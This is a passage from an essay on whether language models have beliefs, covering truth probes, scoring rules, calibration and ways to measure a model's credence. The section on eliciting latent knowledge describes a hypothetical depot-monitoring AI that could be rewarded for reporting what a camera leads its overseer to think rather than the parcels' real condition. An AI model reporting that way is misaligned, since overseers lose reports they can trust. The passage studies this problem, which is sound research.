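For the independent checker this gives (0.878 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 92%, which is correct. For the pavement sensor it gives 0.91 / 0.90, or about 101%, which is impossible, so the errors can't be independent. If the overlap were smaller and the agreement only 90%, the formula would give 94%, which is wrong but believable, and she would have no such clear warning. She also can't know that the sensor is right about rain on 95% of days unless she already has some better way to tell when it rains.

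Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help. Ten pavement sensors would all wrongly indicate rain on the cleaning days. A gauge that catches falling water would be more useful, even if it were less accurate overall, because it would go wrong on different days. Using one language model to grade another carries a similar risk if both were trained on much of the same text.

### Labels that record what people think

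Shared errors are especially hard to rule out when the check is human judgement. If a probe is trained on people's labels, it is difficult to tell whether it has learned to detect truth or what people would judge to be true.

Suppose people label 1,000 statements and get 970 right, and a model's activations contain both a "truth signal", which is always correct, and a "judgement signal", which always matches what people would say. A probe that reads the truth signal will match 970 labels, and one that reads the judgement signal will match all 1,000. Training will therefore favour the judgement signal, and the researchers will record its accuracy as 100% when it is really 97%. If they find and remove the 30 wrong labels, both probes will score 970 out of 970, and the data will favour neither. The probes differ only on statements that people get wrong, and these are among the statements for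 which a probe would be most useful.

AI safety researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, the name of a research programme that Levinstein and Herrmann credit to Christiano and colleagues (2021). An AI system may have information that its overseers lack, and they need a way to get it. Suppose a system runs the robot's depot and reports every evening whether the parcels are in good condition. The engineer checks the reports by looking at a security camera. She will reward a system that reports the condition of the parcels, but also one that reports what the camera will lead her to think. Their reports will differ on an evening when damp from the floor has soaked the undersides of the boxes, which the camera doesn't show.

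One partial remedy is to test the probe with better information than the labellers had. The engineer could ask people who see only the pavement to label each day as rainy or not, and train the probe on every day except the cleaning days. She could then compare its classifications of the cleaning days with a rain gauge. If the probe classifies those days as rainy when the gauge recorded no rain, it has probably learned the labellers' judgement. If it doesn't, she has some evidence that it follows the weather.

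But this works only when somebody has a better check than the labellers do. On questions that nobody can yet answer, she would have to assume that the probe still detects what it detected on easier ones. Avoiding labels doesn't remove the problem either, as we saw with contrast-consistent search.

### Beliefs that answer to the world

Shanahan argues that a system must itself be able to check its claims against reality before we can say that it has beliefs in the full sense. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and then asks a simple chatbot. Both answer "Burundi". Bob can look at a map, ask someone who knows or think it through, and change his mind as a result. A "bare-bones" language model, meaning the trained network on its own, can't do any of this. Shanahan compares it to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge about Burundi but doesn't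 believe anything.

Shanahan also claims that the network's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether the sentences it predicts are true. The experiments on truth directions make this hard to accept, at least for simple facts. But his requirement about evidence doesn't depend on that claim, because a state can correlate well with truth in a system that has no way to correct it when it is wrong. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was concerned with the misuse of words and wasn't defending a reductionist view of these models.

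He also leaves open the possibility that an AI system could have beliefs. If a system regularly consults a trustworthy source and changes its answers accordingly, he thinks the word "belief" becomes "a little less misleading". He is more cautious about systems that take in images, since one that reports a dog may be responding to a kennel. He is also cautious about robots, because the language model in SayCan, the system that fetched a sponge, had learned language only from text, not by talking with others about a world they shared.

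Many systems of 2026 can do more than a simple chatbot. A model taking the FrontierMath test can write a program, run it, read the output and try a different approach before submitting an answer. If the model guessed that n² + n + 41 is always prime, it could test a few hundred numbers and drop the idea. The program's output doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the formula, so this checks the guess against something outside the text, although the check is narrow. In the runs that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes, models could also search the web. A search is a weaker check on most subjects because it mainly finds other people's testimony, perhaps including pages the model learned from.

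Shanahan requires a system to update appropriately on evidence, so access to evidence is not enough. A model that abandons a correct answer merely because a user keeps objecting has changed it for a bad reason. When a program's output corrects a mistake in one conversation, the network's weights don't change, so the next conversation may begin with the same mistake. This fits Shanahan's view that if anything here has beliefs, it is the whole system rather than the language model inside it.

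Shanahan would probably still hesitate to say that such systems literally believe things, because he thinks talk of belief applies primarily to people who share a world and an evolutionary history. That is a reason to use the word carefully, but a system can respond to evidence without sharing our history. If the delivery robot compared W with a rain gauge after every trip and learned to ignore W on mornings when the cleaner had been out, it would be using evidence of the actual weather to correct its view.

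## How is the accuracy of belief-like states graded?

The robot could also learn how much to trust W by comparing it with a rain gauge after every trip. Over the original 1,000 days, it rained on 75% of the days when W was on. On those days, a report of "0.75" seems more accurate than "yes", although on any one day it either rained or didn't.

Accuracy involves three things that come in degrees. A system can be more or less confident in a claim. It can also be right more or less often. W, for example, is right about rain on 92% of days. Finally, a false claim can be closer to or further from the truth. If 10 mm of rain fell, "12 mm" is a better answer than "40 mm".

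None of these requires truth itself to have degrees. "It is raining" is true or false however confident anyone is of it. The 92% is a count of claims, each of which is simply true or false. And "12 mm of rain fell" is false, even though it is nearly right. (Some philosophers do accept degrees of truth for vague claims, such as "it is raining heavily" in a borderline shower, but that is a different issue.)

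### Scoring a credence

A scoring rule can grade someone whose credence in rain was 0.25, which the minimal principle couldn't do. The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A credence of 0.25 scores 0.75², or about 0.56, if it rains, and 0.25², or about 0.06, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and we average the scores over many claims. The log score is minus the logarithm of the credence given to what happened. In base 2, a credence of 0.25 in rain scores 2 bits if it rains and about 0.4 if it doesn't.

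Both rules are proper, meaning that people expect the best score by reporting their actual credence. If someone's credence is p and she reports r, her expected Brier score is

> p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when r = p, so her expected penalty is lowest when she reports honestly. For the log score, the expected penalty is −p log r − (1 − p) log (1 − r), which is also lowest at r = p.

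Some rules that look just as sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported credence r and the truth value, someone with a credence of 0.75 would expect a penalty of 0.75 − 0.5r. This is lowest when r = 1, so she would do best to claim certainty.

Here are three ways for the robot to report rain:

| Report | Average Brier score | Average log score (bits) |
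|---|---|---|
| 1 when W is on, 0 when it is off | 0.080 | Infinite |
| 0.75 when W is on, 0.026 when it is off | 0.064 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 every day | 0.160 | 0.72 |

The first robot is wrong on 80 days and loses a full point for each. The second reports how often it rained in the record, which was on 20 of the 760 days when W was off. The third ignores W and always reports the base rate, the overall share of rainy days.

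The log score is infinite in the first row because that robot gave rain a credence of 0 on 20 days when it rained. Because the log score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily, errors in the answer key can distort it. The penalty for a credence of 0.99 in a true claim is normally about 0.01 bits, but it rises to 6.6 bits if the key wrongly marks the claim false. The Brier penalty, by contrast, cannot exceed 1.

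### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its credences match frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes the standard definition from A. P. Dawid's work on weather forecasting. On that definition, a forecaster is calibrated if, for every number t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast was t. The first robot is not calibrated, because it rained on only 75% of the days when the robot reported 1. The other two are perfectly calibrated on this record.

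The robot that always reports 0.2 is nevertheless useless for choosing a route, because its reports don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score registers this as well as calibration. We can break it into the score for always reporting the base rate, minus a credit for separating rainy days from dry ones, plus a penalty for poor calibration:

| Report | Base rate | Credit for separation | Penalty for calibration | Brier score |
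|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0.160 | −0.096 | +0.016 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 or 0.026 | 0.160 | −0.096 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Always 0.2 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |

A robot can also lose its calibration when circumstances change, even if nothing inside it does. In the city that sent its cleaner out on 400 days, it rained on only about a third of the days when W was on. A robot that still reported 0.75 and 0.026 there would have a Brier score of 0.238, which is worse than if it always reported 0.2.

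Pretraining encourages calibration in language models because it grades their predictions by the log score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this tends to remove at least one kind of miscalibration. If a model's higher probabilities were all too high, scaling them down would improve the score, so training would not yet have finished. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They contrast such models with those that have been through reinforcement learning, whose training no longer aims only at the log score. But their own test of calibration is so easy that a model that had learned nothing about a language and gave every string the same probability would pass it.

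### Why incoherent credences lose

A system's credences can also conflict with one another. A robot with a credence of 0.8 that it is raining and 0.4 that it isn't breaks the rules of probability, because the two should add up to 1. Compare it with a robot whose credences are 0.7 and 0.3, adding the Brier scores for the two claims:

| Credences | Total score if it is raining | Total score if it isn't |
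|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

The coherent robot is more accurate whatever the weather. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the philosopher James Joyce proved a general version of this in 1998. For any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible world.

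In the two-claim case, each pair of credences can be drawn as a point on a graph. The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both worlds. Under a proper rule, coherent credences can't be beaten in both worlds like this. Someone who holds them expects them to score better than any alternative, which would be impossible if some alternative were certain to beat them.

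The result gives a reason to want coherent credences, but coherence alone reveals little about how accurate a particular machine is. If it is raining, incoherent credences of 0.95 in rain and 0.10 in no rain score about 0.01, while coherent credences of 0.3 and 0.7 score 0.98, where lower is better. The theorem guarantees only that some coherent pair beats the incoherent one.

It also matters whether the system is supposed to be accurate. Hofweber and colleagues apply Joyce's argument only to models that aim at truth, for example because developers have fine-tuned them to be truthful. A purely pretrained model learns from text that contradicts itself, so it may be modelling that text correctly when it gives both a claim and its negation a probability above 0.5. Many models have had both kinds of training, which makes their inconsistencies hard to interpret. The theorem also applies only if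 the numbers are the system's credences. If a researcher's numbers for a model don't add up to 1, the researcher's method may be at fault.

### Where is a model's credence?

The 0.75 comes from the record of how often it rained when W was on, because W itself is only ever on or off. There are at least four places to look for a credence in a language model: its next-token probabilities, its stated confidence, the consistency of its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and the output of a probe.

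Hofweber and colleagues start with token probabilities. Their Minimal Assent Connection uses the question "Is it the case that p?" and divides the model's probability of assenting by its probability of either assenting or dissenting:

> credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.50, other forms of assent such as "indeed" 0.10, "no" 0.15, and evasive replies 0.25. The proposed credence is the probability of assent divided by the probability of assent or dissent, which is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. Using the 0.50 for "yes" would ignore the other ways of agreeing, and using the 0.60 for all assent would treat every evasive reply as doubt. Counting only "yes" and "no", as Hofweber and colleagues suggest for practical purposes, gives 0.77. They restrict the method to what they call revealed belief, because it would give the wrong credence for a model that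 was lying.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider a rule with the same ratio and reject it because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude such hedges on purpose, so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. That aim is reasonable, but the exclusion can have odd results. If a model gave "probably" a probability of 0.95, "yes" 0.01 and "no" 0.03, its credence would be 0.25, based on replies with a combined probability of only 0.04.

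Keeling and Street also point out that token probabilities change when researchers reword the question. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities, although they ask the same thing.

Asking a model how confident it is avoids these calculations. But the program picks each token partly at random, so it could have produced a different figure. Another worry, which Keeling and Street take from earlier research, is that a model could produce well-calibrated figures by copying the way a calibrated person talks, whatever its own credences were, if it had any.

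Because a model's answers can vary randomly, it helps to ask the same question many times. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, we might infer a credence of about 0.95. Disagreement among the answers is a useful warning that they may be wrong. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

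The exact frequency is less informative because it depends on the user's settings. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly the program favours the most likely tokens. If a model's only two possible answers have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. The model's weights are the same at each temperature, so it would be strange if its credence had changed. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, as in training, with no restriction on which tokens the program may pick. But with those settings, the frequencies of one-word answers will approach the token probabilities, so the two methods don't provide independent evidence.

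A probe's output may not match the model's own confidence. Contrast-consistent search pushes a probe's outputs towards 0 or 1. A probe trained with labels and a proper score may be well calibrated, but its output estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the activations. Similarly, an engineer who knows only that W is on should have a credence of 0.75 in rain, but it doesn't follow that W represents rain as 75% likely. To show that a model has graded confidence, researchers would need to find a state that varies by degrees and affects the model's decisions accordingly.

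Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven, and that these methods may not measure them even if they exist. They assume that researchers use "credence" to mean a real internal state that explains behaviour. An alternative view, common in economics, is that credences are whatever numbers make sense of an agent's choices. They doubt that researchers had this view in mind, because the evidence consisted of reports and token probabilities rather than consistent choices. More recent work does examine choices.

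### Do the measures agree?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested nine models in three settings, with 500 cases per setting and 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely something was, such as a patient having kidney disease, and 13 asked for a decision. The paper used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number for each case, treated that number as the model's degree of belief, and predicted the other answers from it. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time.

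They then used only the probability the model stated when asked for a number. For the best models, this provided over 90% of the predictive power of the number estimated from all the other answers, but it was much less informative for weaker models. Stated confidence therefore seems to be a better measure of what guides the best models than Keeling and Street's objections might suggest.

The weaker models were also sensitive to how the researchers described a decision. These three instructions are equivalent for someone who wants the best average result:

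- Act if the probability is above one third.
- Treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm.
- Take a bet that wins 2 points if the event occurs and loses 1 if it doesn't.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act if the decision was a bet. The strongest showed little of this effect.

In another experiment, researchers had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So when repeated answers disagree, the model may have reached different credences through different reasoning, rather than reporting one credence imprecisely.

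Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared stated probabilities with decisions in simplified medical diagnosis tasks. As Wilder explains, a belief should summarise all the information a system has about the unknown fact. Once we know the belief, we shouldn't learn anything more about that fact from the system's decision. For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness and recommend treatment for half of them. If 40% of that half are ill, compared with 20% of the rest, the model's decisions drew on information that the stated 30% left out. Yamin and colleagues found such gaps, but only small ones in the strongest models.

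A model whose decisions match its stated confidence isn't necessarily calibrated. If it gave patients a 90% chance of illness and always acted accordingly, it would be consistent even if half of those patients were healthy. *ViTaB-A* (2026) compared confidence with correctness in models that take in images as well as text, when they traced an answer back to the parts of a table that supported it. Confidence was generally between 60% and 80%, but neither the models' internal confidence nor the confidence they stated was a reliable sign that they were right. The task is narrow, so the result may not hold for ordinary factual questions, but it shows that a plausible-looking confidence figure needs to be checked against results on the task in question.

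### Grades that reward guessing

Herrmann and Levinstein describe getting honest credences from people by paying them 1 dollar minus their Brier score. Such payments work no better on a language model than bets do, but developers can use a score to train a model or choose between models. Most of the scores developers use are not proper.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit, the same as a mistake. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it is worth slightly more on average than admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

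They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t / (1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is c, answering is worth c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t) on average, which is positive only when c is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but that doesn't fit its own formula.)

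| Chance that the best answer is right | Average score, right-or-wrong marking | Average score, threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −2.99 |
| 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Under this scheme, researchers could narrow down a model's credence without asking it to state a probability, by varying the threshold and seeing when the model stops answering. A model that always followed the stated threshold correctly would have what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

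Changing the marking wouldn't remove every cause of false answers. Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining produces errors even if all the training text is true. A person's name doesn't indicate her birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date spreads its probability over many plausible dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. A system could avoid such errors by answering only from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know". But marking that gives no credit for "I don't know" discourages that answer, even from a model that could recognise its own uncertainty.

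### How close is a false claim?

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors alike, whatever their size. It penalizes a guessed birthday that is off by a day as much as one that is off by six months.

Even for a single number, we need to choose a scale before we can say which of two errors is smaller. If 10 mm of rain fell, a report of 5 mm is off by 5 mm and a report of 16 mm is off by 6 mm, so the first is closer in absolute terms. But the first is off by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 1.6, so the second is closer in proportion.

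Theories are harder to compare because they make several claims at once, and the number of mistakes in a theory depends on the vocabulary used to count them. Suppose a day is rainy, windy and cold. A report that it is dry, windy and cold makes one mistake, and a report that it is dry, calm and warm makes three. But suppose the questions about wind and cold are replaced with whether rain and wind match (both present or both absent) and whether rain and cold match. The first report then makes three mistakes and the second makes one.

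| Question | Truth | Dry, windy, cold | Dry, calm, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it raining? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it windy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it cold? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do rain and wind match? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do rain and cold match? | Yes | No | Yes |

On the first three questions, "dry, windy, cold" has one mistake and "dry, calm, warm" has three. If we ask about rain and the two matches instead, "dry, windy, cold" has three mistakes and "dry, calm, warm" has one. The answers to either set of questions determine the answers to the other, so neither set leaves out information that the other contains.

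For practical purposes, it may be better to weight mistakes by the harm they do than to insist on natural properties. If an unexpected shower ruins the parcels and an unexpected breeze doesn't, the engineer should care most about whether a report is right about the rain. Some philosophers did insist on natural properties to rule out "norther than", and windiness does seem more natural than matching. But scientific theories often disagree about which properties are natural.
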